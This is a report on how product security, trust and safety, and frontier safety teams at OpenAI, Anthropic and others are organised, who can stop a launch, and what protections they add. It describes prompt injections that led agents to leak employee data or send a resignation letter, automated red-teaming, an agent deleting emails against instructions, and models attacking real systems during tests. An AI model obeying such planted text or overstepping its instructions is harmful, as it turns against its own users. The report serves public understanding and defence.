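# How product security and trust teams inside AI companies shape the safety of released models

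## Who keeps a released AI model safe?

AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, employ several groups to keep their models from doing harm. Product security teams protect an AI product, its code, its accounts and its users' data by finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Trust and safety teams write the usage rules, detect misuse and act against users who break the rules. Both work on products already in use, and this report calls them "product safety teams". Frontier safety researchers study dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour (a model acting against what its developers or users intend) in the most advanced models, often before public release.

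### How an email assistant can fail

When an assistant reads and sends a person's email, different kinds of failure call for different staff. An attacker can cause one kind without ever touching the product. In 2025, outside security researchers sent OpenAI an example of an email that read like a routine follow-up about a restructuring. Further down were instructions for any assistant processing the inbox to take an employee's name and address from another message and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The user had asked ChatGPT only to research the day's emails for information about a new employee process. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the attack worked 50% of the time in testing.

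*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that OpenAI's staff devised against the company's own product. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as clicking and sending as well as writing text. In the test, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email during the task and sent the resignation letter. Finding and fixing such vulnerabilities is mostly product security work, but part of the remedy is retraining the model, which security engineers don't do alone.

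Trust and safety teams handle misuse by people who don't need to break into anything, such as a user who asks the assistant to write fraudulent mail in bulk. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its testers found that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam, so the company built new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for suspicious accounts. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when automated checks flag a likely attempt to get spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Staff also investigate patterns across an account and can warn the user or close the account.

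Some failures involve no attacker or criminal. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one from February 2026, when Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It deleted hundreds of messages instead. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. She called it a "rookie mistake". She had tried the agent on a small practice inbox, and her real one was too large for the instructions that had worked there. Ahmed mentions "compaction effects", which arise when an agent condenses its earlier context to save room and can lose an instruction. The agent most likely lost Yue's instruction this way, and nothing in the account suggests it had a hidden aim.

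Responsibility is less clear when a model acts against instructions and the user needs to stop it from a phone. The model's behavior is a classic subject of frontier safety research, but a stop button that works from a phone is an ordinary product feature. OpenAI has an Agent Safety team for problems that involve both. In the job advertisement *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, the company asks for people who will "mine incidents" and turn real failures into training material and tests.

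### What each group does all day

Job advertisements are a decent guide to who does what, since a company has little reason to misdescribe a job to the people it wants to hire. OpenAI's advertisement for an *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* describes a product security engineer who attacks the company's own agents to find flaws in how applications, tools and models interact. The engineer reports each flaw with steps to reproduce it and an assessment of its impact, presses the engineering team to fix it, and checks that the fix works.

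Trust and safety teams hire from quite different careers. OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator* role is for someone with at least 12 years' experience of violent offenders or similar threats, perhaps from law enforcement or social work. The investigator works on-call shifts and handles urgent threats to life that the automated tools missed. Anthropic's equivalent team, Safeguards, combines policy writers, enforcement staff, data scientists, threat analysts and engineers.

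The Preparedness team is OpenAI's nearest counterpart to frontier safety research. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, its members measure and predict what advanced models can do, try to have protections ready for "extreme threats that might arise in the future", and maintain the company's framework of targets for those protections.

In *AI Safety Part I*, slides for a Stanford course on trust and safety, Stamos (2026) sorts the wider field by the question each community asks. The AI security community asks how someone could hack the AI, the trust and safety community asks how people are misusing it, and alignment researchers ask whether AI will kill us. Stamos gives the alignment community a time horizon of four to 25 years. That now looks too long for much of the work, because OpenAI's Preparedness researchers also build protections for models already in use.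 With that correction, the groups compare roughly as follows.

| | Product security | Trust and safety | Frontier safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Outsiders who attack the product or its users | Users who put the product to harmful use | Dangerous capabilities; models that act against instructions |
| Time horizon | Now | Now, sometimes within hours | From the current model to those years away |
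| Typical output | Reproducible findings and fixes | Usage rules, detection systems, account bans | Capability tests, new protections |
| Typical measure | Severity of flaws; whether fixes hold | How common a harm is; how often safeguards hit harmless users | Test results for capability and misalignment |
| Usual authority | Rates flaws and presses engineers to fix them | Restricts answers, warns users, closes accounts | Sets targets for the protections a model needs |

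The last row describes everyday powers. Whether a team can also refuse a launch depends on reporting lines, which vary by company.

### Borders that move

Real organisations don't divide the work as neatly as the table does. The clearest example is Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which the company set up after releasing Constitutional Classifiers, a system for blocking attempts to get around Claude's rules. Anthropic gave the team three founding topics: making models robust to such attempts, automating the search for weaknesses, and monitoring models for both misuse and misalignment. These are research problems, and misalignment in particular falls under frontier safety. Yet the team works closely with the wider Safeguards organisation, which builds the deployment systems and maintains the usage rules. Anthropic says that researchers placed there learn quickly whether a technique works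 in the live product, and that seeing real use helps them decide which threats to study. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* also lists among the duties passing patterns of abuse to research teams, who can then harden the model in training.

OpenAI has similar overlaps. The department that investigates violent users has also advertised for someone to investigate models, in OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*. This person looks through real activity for models that work around obstacles, persist when they should stop or extend their own capabilities. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* describes a threat intelligence team in the security department that pursues both people who try to compromise the company's systems and people who misuse its models, although pursuing misuse sounds like trust and safety work. When OpenAI (2026) opened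 a reward programme for safety flaws beside its older one for security flaws, it warned that staff might move a report from one to the other "depending on scope and ownership".

So a team's name is weak evidence of what it does. It makes more sense to ask whether the adversary is an outsider, the user, or nobody, and what the team can change.

### The working vocabulary

A model is the trained system that takes in text or images and produces a response. A product is the model plus everything the company builds around it, including the app, the user accounts, the tools the model can operate, and a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions the developer places before the user's words. Production safeguards are the protective layers around the model, such as the system prompt, permission checks and monitoring. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, points out that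 one organisation often builds the model and another builds the application. A weakness in one model can therefore appear in many products, and a product can add its own risks, for example by giving the model access to private files.

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user enters to get a model to break its own rules. A universal jailbreak works across many questions. In OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), for instance, entrants had to find a single prompt that would defeat the model's protections on all ten biological and chemical questions in a set. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes a prompt injection as an attack in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, slips instructions into material that the model reads. The restructuring email was a prompt injection, and the user was its victim. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection and has a "direct" kind in which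 the user is the attacker. The distinction matters for staffing because closing the user's account is a sensible response to a jailbreak but doesn't stop a third party's prompt injection.

Safeguard classifiers are models that read prompts, outputs or actions and flag or block prohibited ones. Anthropic runs several at once, each detecting a different kind of harm, and they have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models handle text). At that scale, even a small false positive rate (the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged) is a serious problem. As a hypothetical example, a product might handle 100 million messages a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 9,500 harmful messages and about 100,000 harmless ones each day, so roughly eleven in twelve flags would be mistakes.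 This is a large part of why trust and safety teams also employ human reviewers and look at whole accounts.

Red teaming means attacking one's own system, or hiring others to, in order to find weaknesses. Companies increasingly automate it. OpenAI, for example, trained a model to write prompt injections against the Atlas agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator returns a full record of how the agent would react. The attacking model uses this record to revise its attempt, and repeats the cycle several times before choosing a final version. This process produced the resignation email.

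A few kinds of document and programme come up constantly:

- A system card is the report that a company publishes with a new model, giving the results of its safety tests.
- A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope.
- A CVE is a public identifier for a software vulnerability, which lets customers and scanning tools track it.
- A postmortem is a company's written account of a failure, its causes and the changes made.

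Security flaws in AI products can get CVEs, just as flaws in other software do. CVE-2025-32711 is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, that let an attacker steal data without the victim clicking on anything. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it.

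### Why a model flaw is not a software bug

Product security developed to deal with software bugs. An engineer can usually reproduce a bug at will, find the faulty lines, correct them and ship a patch. Engineers can still fix parts of an AI product this way, but mostly not the model itself.

One difference is that model behaviour is probabilistic, so the same input can produce different results. If an attack works one time in five, an attacker who tries it on ten inboxes has an 89% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. Fixes are also harder to verify. If an engineer tests a fix ten times, a flaw that still occurs 5% of the time will go undetected about 60% of the time.

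There may also be no discrete flaw to patch. Prompt injection is usually compared with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which someone types a command into, say, the name field of a web form and a badly built site executes it. NIST calls the underlying flaw similar because in both cases instructions and data reach the system through the same channel. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts the resemblance but argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it misleads people about the cure. Programmers solved SQL injection by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database can never run the entry as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text in its input, and training it to favour the developer's instructions makes an attack less likely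 to succeed but doesn't rule it out.

David C prefers to compare language models to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into using them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage with fixed rules outside the model. One such rule is that a model reading text from a stranger should have only the stranger's privileges. An email assistant under this rule couldn't send or delete anything while reading outside mail, which is safe but removes much of the reason for having one. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

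OpenAI now holds much the same position. It compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds because callers will sometimes fool the worker. After its automated attacker found a new class of injections against Atlas, the company shipped a retrained model and stronger surrounding safeguards. It also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", which a traditional security team would rarely say about a bug it had just fixed.

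Many harmful uses don't require a bug. Someone sending fraudulent mail is using the product as built, and each message may look innocent on its own. Some abuse, such as an automated influence campaign, shows up only in aggregate, so Anthropic has software summarise individual interactions and then analyse the summaries account by account. Severity scales written for software don't obviously cover this kind of misuse. Microsoft rates security vulnerabilities by their effect, so a prompt injection that steals another user's data without any click counts as critical. It gives harmful content, such as incitement to violence, no severity rating and classes it only as in or out of scope for investigation. Google similarly leaves jailbreaks out of its AI bug bounty but encourages people to report them by other means, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

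### What outsiders can see

Most of this work happens out of public view, and much of the public record consists of the companies' own system cards, postmortems, threat reports, bounty rules, disclosure policies and job advertisements. These documents are good evidence of what a company has committed to, and often of how a particular attack worked. They are much weaker evidence of how well a team performs, because the company chooses which failures and figures to publish. Job advertisements also describe only intended duties. Stamos cites a Stanford finding that AI developers are least open about how people use their models after release and what effects that use has, which is the area where product safety teams do most of their work.

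CVE entries and government guidance are more independent, though CVEs suit software bugs better than model behaviour. Academic researchers can attack a released product and publish their success rates, but they cannot see how many real attackers succeeded. Press reports and incident databases cover some of what companies leave out, but their reliability varies. For example, the OECD's public incident monitor includes the entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Its summary, labelled "AI generated", says that the agent "ignored her commands" but omits the oversized inbox, a detail that is public because Yue admitted the mistake.

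## Where do these teams sit, and who can stop a launch?

A launch gate is a check that a product must pass before release, with a named person or body who can refuse the release. Many checks inside AI companies are required, but no named person or body can refuse the release. A security engineer may rate a flaw as critical and press for a fix, but if the product's manager can accept the risk and ship anyway, the rating is only advice. A safety team's power to stop a bad launch therefore depends on whom its head reports to and who can ship over its objection.

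### Four places to put a safety team

Companies use four basic arrangements, usually in combination. Here, "review board" means a panel of staff or executives who judge launches, not the company's board of directors.

| Arrangement | Who reports to whom | Who can refuse a release | Who can overrule the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central team with a veto | Safety staff report to their own head, who reports to an executive outside product and research | The head of the team | The chief executive or the directors |
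| Team inside research | Safety staff report up to the head of research | Usually the head of research, whom the team advises | The chief executive or the directors |
| Specialists inside product groups | Each specialist reports to a manager in the group that builds the product | The product's manager | Executives above that manager |
| Review board above them all | Members keep their usual jobs and managers, and meet to judge launches | The review board if its decisions bind, otherwise the executive it advises | The chief executive or the directors |

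In all four cases, the chief executive can normally make the final decision within the company, so an internal veto holds only as long as the chief executive respects it. Directors can overrule the chief executive, but they are mostly part-time and rely on what management tells them. Specialists inside product groups formally have the weakest position, because the manager they would have to defy is usually also responsible for the launch date.

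### Who decides at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* governs launches that might cause severe harm. Staff first run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. A review board called the Safety Advisory Group reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. If the evidence is too weak to judge, the group can ask for expert red teaming or laboratory studies. For a model over the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, the protections against each route and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the protections insufficient and propose others.

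Product safety teams matter most to the Safeguards Report. One argument it can use is that monitoring will catch malicious users before they do harm on an unacceptable scale. Evidence for this might include how fast human reviewers respond to alerts, or how long the company takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak. A trust and safety team can therefore supply the evidence that gets a model released, but the framework doesn't guarantee that team a seat on the Safety Advisory Group.

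The group cannot refuse a launch. It makes recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes every go/no-go decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. Under the rules, leadership can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster".

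The directors sit above the chief executive, and their Safety and Security Committee has become more independent since it was created. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with four members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, as Aaron Holmes reported in The Information. Altman would therefore have helped oversee his own decisions. Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the company turned it into an independent oversight committee that September, with authority to delay launches. The 2025 framework is vaguer about the committee's own power. It lets the committee review decisions and demand reports, but gives the power to reverse a decision to "the Board".

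OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, doesn't name a decision-maker. Its chapter on responsibility lists two legal entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC for the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European Union, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details. The directors of the Irish company oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes, but it is unclear whether they could keep a model out of Europe after Altman had approved it.

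These rules also leave out most of what product safety teams do. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The governance framework is a little wider but also concerns severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion. An email assistant that a stranger can turn against its user would normally cause far less harm than that. OpenAI requires security reviews of sensitive components before releasing its most capable models, but the framework names nobody who can hold a product back until engineers fix an ordinary flaw.

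Political manipulation shows how a risk can move outside the checks that can stop a launch. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations, which are trust and safety work. The 2026 governance framework restores "harmful manipulation" as a risk category, but OpenAI argues there that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. That may well be right, since influence campaigns are hard to recognise from a model's test answers. Relying on monitoring also means that the trust and safety team can act only after the product is released.

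### OpenAI's reorganisations, 2023 to July 2026

Dave Willner, the head of OpenAI's trust and safety division, stepped down in July 2023. By December the company had given up looking for a successor and was replacing the division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Superalignment on aligning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and Preparedness on safety assessments. Only Safety Systems focused mainly on products in use. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes its job as reducing risks after deployment, for instance by protecting users' privacy and keeping models from giving false information.

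In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) says that its "platform safety teams" ban scammers and do other trust and safety work, then pass what they learn to the "upstream safety teams". The word "upstream" implies that the people who deal with actual abuse come at the end of the process, after others have built and tested the model.

Most of the later news about OpenAI closing safety teams concerned frontier safety research. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists the closures: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October, and Mission Alignment in February 2026. None of these teams handled user bans or security patches, so the closures are weak evidence of how well OpenAI protects its current users. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, described OpenAI's safety teams more fully during the court fight between Elon Musk and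 Altman. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports his list: safety systems, preparedness, alignment, a policy team that writes the rules for model behaviour, and several investigations teams. Kolter added that other teams had taken over some of the closed teams' research.

The changes of 2026 affected product safety teams more directly. The Information reported that Altman told staff in March that he was giving up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres. Safety reportedly moved under research, and security under the organisation in charge of scaling. Altman formally remained the person who approves launches, but he now had a manager between him and each team. A prompt injection flaw can need both a security fix and retraining. Because the two teams were now in different branches of the company, a disagreement between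 them over which to do first might have to go up to Altman.

OpenAI merged safety and research in July. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reported that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head under Glaese. The newsletter writer aidatumpoint adds in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. If so, two managers stand between the head of Safety Systems and Altman. Zeff gives no reason for Heidecke's departure, so the departure is weak evidence that he opposed the merger.

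Chen explained the change in a memo to staff, writing that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn". As a result, he wrote, the company had bigger safety coordination problems than ever before. In a separate statement to Zeff, Chen said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Earlier involvement would help with one problem. When a company releases a model every few months, a team that first sees it in the final weeks has time to add a classifier but hardly any time to retrain the model.

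The memo also supports the view that, if faster releases are straining the safety work, the company could slow them instead of moving the teams. Under the new structure, the safety teams would have to make that case to the executive responsible for the pace of research. The products belong to a different branch, led by Greg Brockman, the company's president, who also took charge of go-to-market strategy in July, according to Zeff. It is unclear from press accounts of the merger where the platform safety teams now sit, although these are the staff most likely to object to a new product feature.

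### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) summarises an August Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during internal tests. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, was staying at the company to work on AI that improves itself. Brockman defended the restructuring, which was described as bringing "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" (CTech, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*).

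An OpenAI spokesperson then denied the central claim, telling TNW on August 18, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, the "head of safety". TNW added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

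Both accounts say that several senior people now divide the work by subject, but they disagree about whether those people still make up a team. They all report to Jain, so OpenAI has a team in that sense. But the denial doesn't establish that OpenAI still has a group with its own leader, whose whole job is to assess catastrophic risk across subjects.

OpenAI probably kept its preparedness work and most of the people doing it but gave up, at least for a time, the full-time job of coordinating it. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, the job was to lead the strategy and execution of the entire Preparedness Framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The post was still filled in early July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Scandinaro's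 new subject is only one part of that job, and the statement to TNW named no successor for the rest.

The change may still have been smaller than "disbanded" implies. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that OpenAI had said as early as April 2025 that preparedness work was spread across its teams, with governance under the Safety Advisory Group. On that account, the work briefly had a single owner again during Scandinaro's roughly five months in charge.

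Later documents could settle much of this. The 2026 governance framework lists the head of preparedness among the officials who may propose changes to it. In August, OpenAI was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The denial will look right if both documents keep the post and OpenAI names the person who holds it, but if the title disappears, the Financial Times was closer to the truth.

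Preparedness never had formal power to stop a launch, so the dispute is about who gathers and judges the evidence. TNW writes that a named team used to decide whether a model had reached a critical threshold, but under the written rules, the Safety Advisory Group judged the threshold and leadership made the final decision.

OpenAI's conduct that August shows how little outsiders can tell about who used these powers. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that test results and expert assessments "have led us to conclude" that a coming model might have critical cyber capabilities. The company slowed development and, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes, released the model in September with stronger protections. OpenAI's process could evidently still slow a model down after July. But TNW noted at the time that OpenAI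 had not said who made the August decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the reorganised safety teams forced it, supported it or only heard about it.

### Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Meta

Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to specifying who can stop a launch. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. If they approve it, they must share the decision with the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. The officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, was closely involved in the research, as a co-founder who also leads much of the company's science. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, so it doesn't settle whether the Safeguards team could hold back a product because it would help spammers.

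Microsoft separates the people who find problems from the people who decide whether to launch. Its AI Red Team attacks products before release and reports what it finds. Its Office of Responsible AI writes the rules and oversees reviews of sensitive uses. For the most capable models, the Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 gives the final decision to the "Executive Officers" in charge of AI governance or their delegates, but doesn't name them.

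Microsoft also shares a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. OpenAI said in 2023 that the board approves decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability. As described, this is an unusually strong check because it gives another company a say over a release. But the decision-making rules in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework give the board no role, and the 2026 governance framework doesn't mention it. It is unclear whether the board can still stop a launch.

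Google relies on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and lists examples, including two safety councils at Google DeepMind and a trust and safety compliance council. It does not specify which individual would sign a refusal or who could overrule one.

Meta has reportedly gone furthest in handing reviews back to product teams. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually get an instant decision with a list of requirements, and then check for itself that it had met them. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex issues. But internal documents seen by NPR showed that the company was considering automation for sensitive areas, including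 AI safety and risks to young people. Under Meta's 2025 framework, "a leadership team" whose members were not named decided whether to release its most advanced models.

These companies revise their frameworks often, so the 2025 versions may no longer describe exactly who decides.

### Close to the engineers or independent of them?

The argument for embedding safety staff among researchers and engineers is mainly that it helps them find and fix problems. TNW points out that people in a central team are not the ones closest to the models, and that their warnings can be filed and forgotten. Several safety experts told Holmes of The Information in 2024 that separating Superalignment from OpenAI's other researchers may have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Embedding should help most when the fix requires changing the model itself, as when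 product security engineers need researchers to retrain it against a new kind of prompt injection.

The argument for independence is that engineers may not want to fix a problem, or may not have time. According to TNW, critics of the July merger say a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. An embedded specialist who recommends a delay has to persuade a manager whose own plans depend on the launch.

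Independent teams are also better placed to see risks that cross from one subject to another. Suppose the cyber lead finds that a model is very good at breaking into computers but judges the protections against malicious users to be adequate. Meanwhile, a product security engineer finds that planted emails can sometimes take over the model's email agent, and rates this as a risk to the user's data. Each assessment is reasonable on its own, but someone has to read both to notice that a stranger can sometimes take over the model through an innocent person's account and use it to break into computers. At OpenAI, that task falls to Jain and the Safety Advisory Group, who also have a lot of other material to read.

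A separate team can still lack power. Superalignment had its own leaders and a public promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power, but *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* cites a Fortune report that the team never got the promised share. The Safety Advisory Group is also separate from the product teams, but it can't refuse a launch. Separation seems to help only when a team also has its own resources and can make decisions that others can't simply ignore.

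Safety staff can work with the engineers every day and still report to someone outside research and product who can refuse a release and take a dispute to the directors. OpenAI has moved towards embedding its safety staff, but its published rules don't provide for such a person, because only directors can formally overrule the chief executive, and they are far removed from the engineering work. On the public evidence, embedding is a plausible way to improve the fixes, but there is little reason to think it strengthens anyone's ability to refuse a release.

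Counting refused launches wouldn't show which structure works better. If a company embeds its safety staff and refusals fall to zero, the staff may be fixing problems early, or they may have stopped objecting. Flaws found after release would help show which, because flaws that staff knew about before launch should be rare if they are fixing problems early and more common if they have lost their standing to object.

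Embedding should lead staff to raise concerns earlier in training, which dates would help show, and lead engineers to change the model itself more often instead of adding filters at the end. If splitting the work by subject causes problems, teams should miss flaws that span two subjects more often than flaws within one. OpenAI's July merger allows a before-and-after comparison, although a messy one, because the models also became more capable and the release cycles shorter.

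A public count of how often OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised against a release, and how often leadership went ahead anyway, would show more about who can stop a launch than another organisation chart. Much of the record needed for that count should already exist, because OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports that reach the group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations.

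## What do these teams change in a released model?

Short of refusing a launch, a product safety team can ask for changes to the model or build protections around it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, from August 2025, covers the whole process, from writing the rules to watching how people use the finished product. Spam is a useful example of that process because Anthropic found a spam problem shortly before one launch and published what it did about it.

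### Spam, from the rulebook to the live product

The process starts with the Usage Policy, in which Anthropic's Safeguards team defines what people may use Claude for. Staff consider how likely a misuse is, how large it could get, and which of five kinds of harm it could cause: physical, psychological, economic, societal, or harm to a person's autonomy. Anthropic describes this as a way to structure discussion, not a formal grading system. One spam message does very little harm of any kind, so the case for a rule against spam rests almost entirely on scale. Spam is also awkward for the later steps, because several of them examine one conversation at a time.

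Outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health then help test the policy. They identify areas of concern, and staff give the model difficult prompts in those areas and compare its answers with the rules. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, to find out when Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic responded by adding a banner to its website rather than changing the model. The banner sent people with election questions to authoritative sources such as TurboVote. Anthropic doesn't list spam among these partners' specialisms, but a summary of its safety practices updated in July 2026 includes fraud among the misuses that its red teams test for.

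The Safeguards team also influences fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Its staff discuss with the fine-tuning teams what Claude should and shouldn't do. When tests turn up harmful answers, the teams can update the reward model, a second model whose scores for Claude's answers determine which behaviours training reinforces. This work helps Claude learn to recognise attempts to create fraudulent content. ThroughLine, an online crisis support company, also helped Anthropic work out how Claude should respond to people who talk about self-harm, so that it wouldn't simply refuse to engage with them.

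Training can only partly prevent spam, because a request for an email about a discount looks the same whether the sender has 200 customers who signed up for it or a stolen list of two million addresses.

Before a release, Anthropic staff test whether the training worked. They try requests that clearly break the rules, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Claude models grade the answers, and people check the grades. Anthropic also works with governments and other companies to measure how much a model would help an attacker with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

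At this stage, Anthropic's testers found that the computer-use tool could help people generate and distribute spam. Distribution was probably the bigger worry, since an ordinary chatbot can write a thousand messages but a person still has to send them. Besides the new detection methods and the ability to disable the tool for suspicious accounts, Anthropic added protections against prompt injection before the launch.

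Switching off the sending tool for individual accounts is a fairly mild measure. A suspected spammer can still talk to Claude, so a mistake harms an innocent user much less than a ban would. Anthropic could instead have made the tool worse at handling messages for everyone, but that would have mostly affected people doing ordinary office work. The prompt injection protections have a different purpose, because the user is the likely victim of those attacks. Anthropic gives no figures for how much spam the tool would have added or how many accounts have since lost it, so the example is weak evidence of how well the changes worked. It is still good evidence that a test result can change a product before launch.

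Once the product is live, Anthropic relies on safeguard classifiers, which are Claude models given special instructions or fine-tuned for the job. When a classifier suspects spam, Anthropic can add instructions to the conversation, which it calls "response steering". This makes most sense when the classifier could easily be wrong. If it flags a charity's request for help with a newsletter, blocking the request would be a bad mistake, but extra instructions could still leave Claude free to write the newsletter. Classifiers can't catch everything without also flagging many harmless users.

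The last step is monitoring across many conversations. One of Anthropic's tools groups conversations into broad topics, which lets staff see how common a use is while protecting users' privacy. Anthropic also summarizes computer use account by account, which works better for spam than judging each message separately. Threat analysts look for unusual spikes in an account's activity and compare what they find with industry reports and discussions on social media and hacker forums. Anthropic uses what it learns to revise its Usage Policy, its classifiers and the training of later models.

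### How OpenAI describes the same work

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, starts with what a model might do before it has any users, whereas Anthropic's account starts with what users may do. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software safely. When staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After public release, the company aims to protect against both misuse and misalignment at scale. The document ends by describing how OpenAI responds to incidents and discloses them.

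The two accounts probably differ partly because they are 15 months apart. In that time, models from both companies broke into real computer systems during tests, which gave OpenAI good reason to start with containment.

The two companies' monitoring also differs in emphasis. Anthropic's 2025 account focuses mostly on users with bad intentions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for misaligned model behaviour across all outside use that involves tools. OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" against such behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer that also shows where alignment needs work.

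OpenAI also lets its business customers' administrators limit Astra to approved websites and desktop applications, and manage uploads and downloads. In the company's computer-use test, which covered mistakes such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that asking for confirmation and adding an automated review further improved both models' results, so these checks are apparently still useful even with better training.

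### Changing the weights or changing the surroundings

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, while adding a system prompt, a classifier or a permission check does not. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) makes the same distinction between "model-level mitigations", such as training a model to resist prompt injections, and "product-level mitigations".

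Changing the product is usually faster than retraining the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the company's new model had become worse in some ways at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service, so users there didn't have to wait for another model. It planned to address the problem in training for future releases. Retraining can also be quick, as when OpenAI shipped a retrained model for its Atlas browser, but staff have to test the new weights for side effects because a new model can get worse at something its predecessor did well. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found its two newest models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and had to adjust when they refuse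 high-risk requests.

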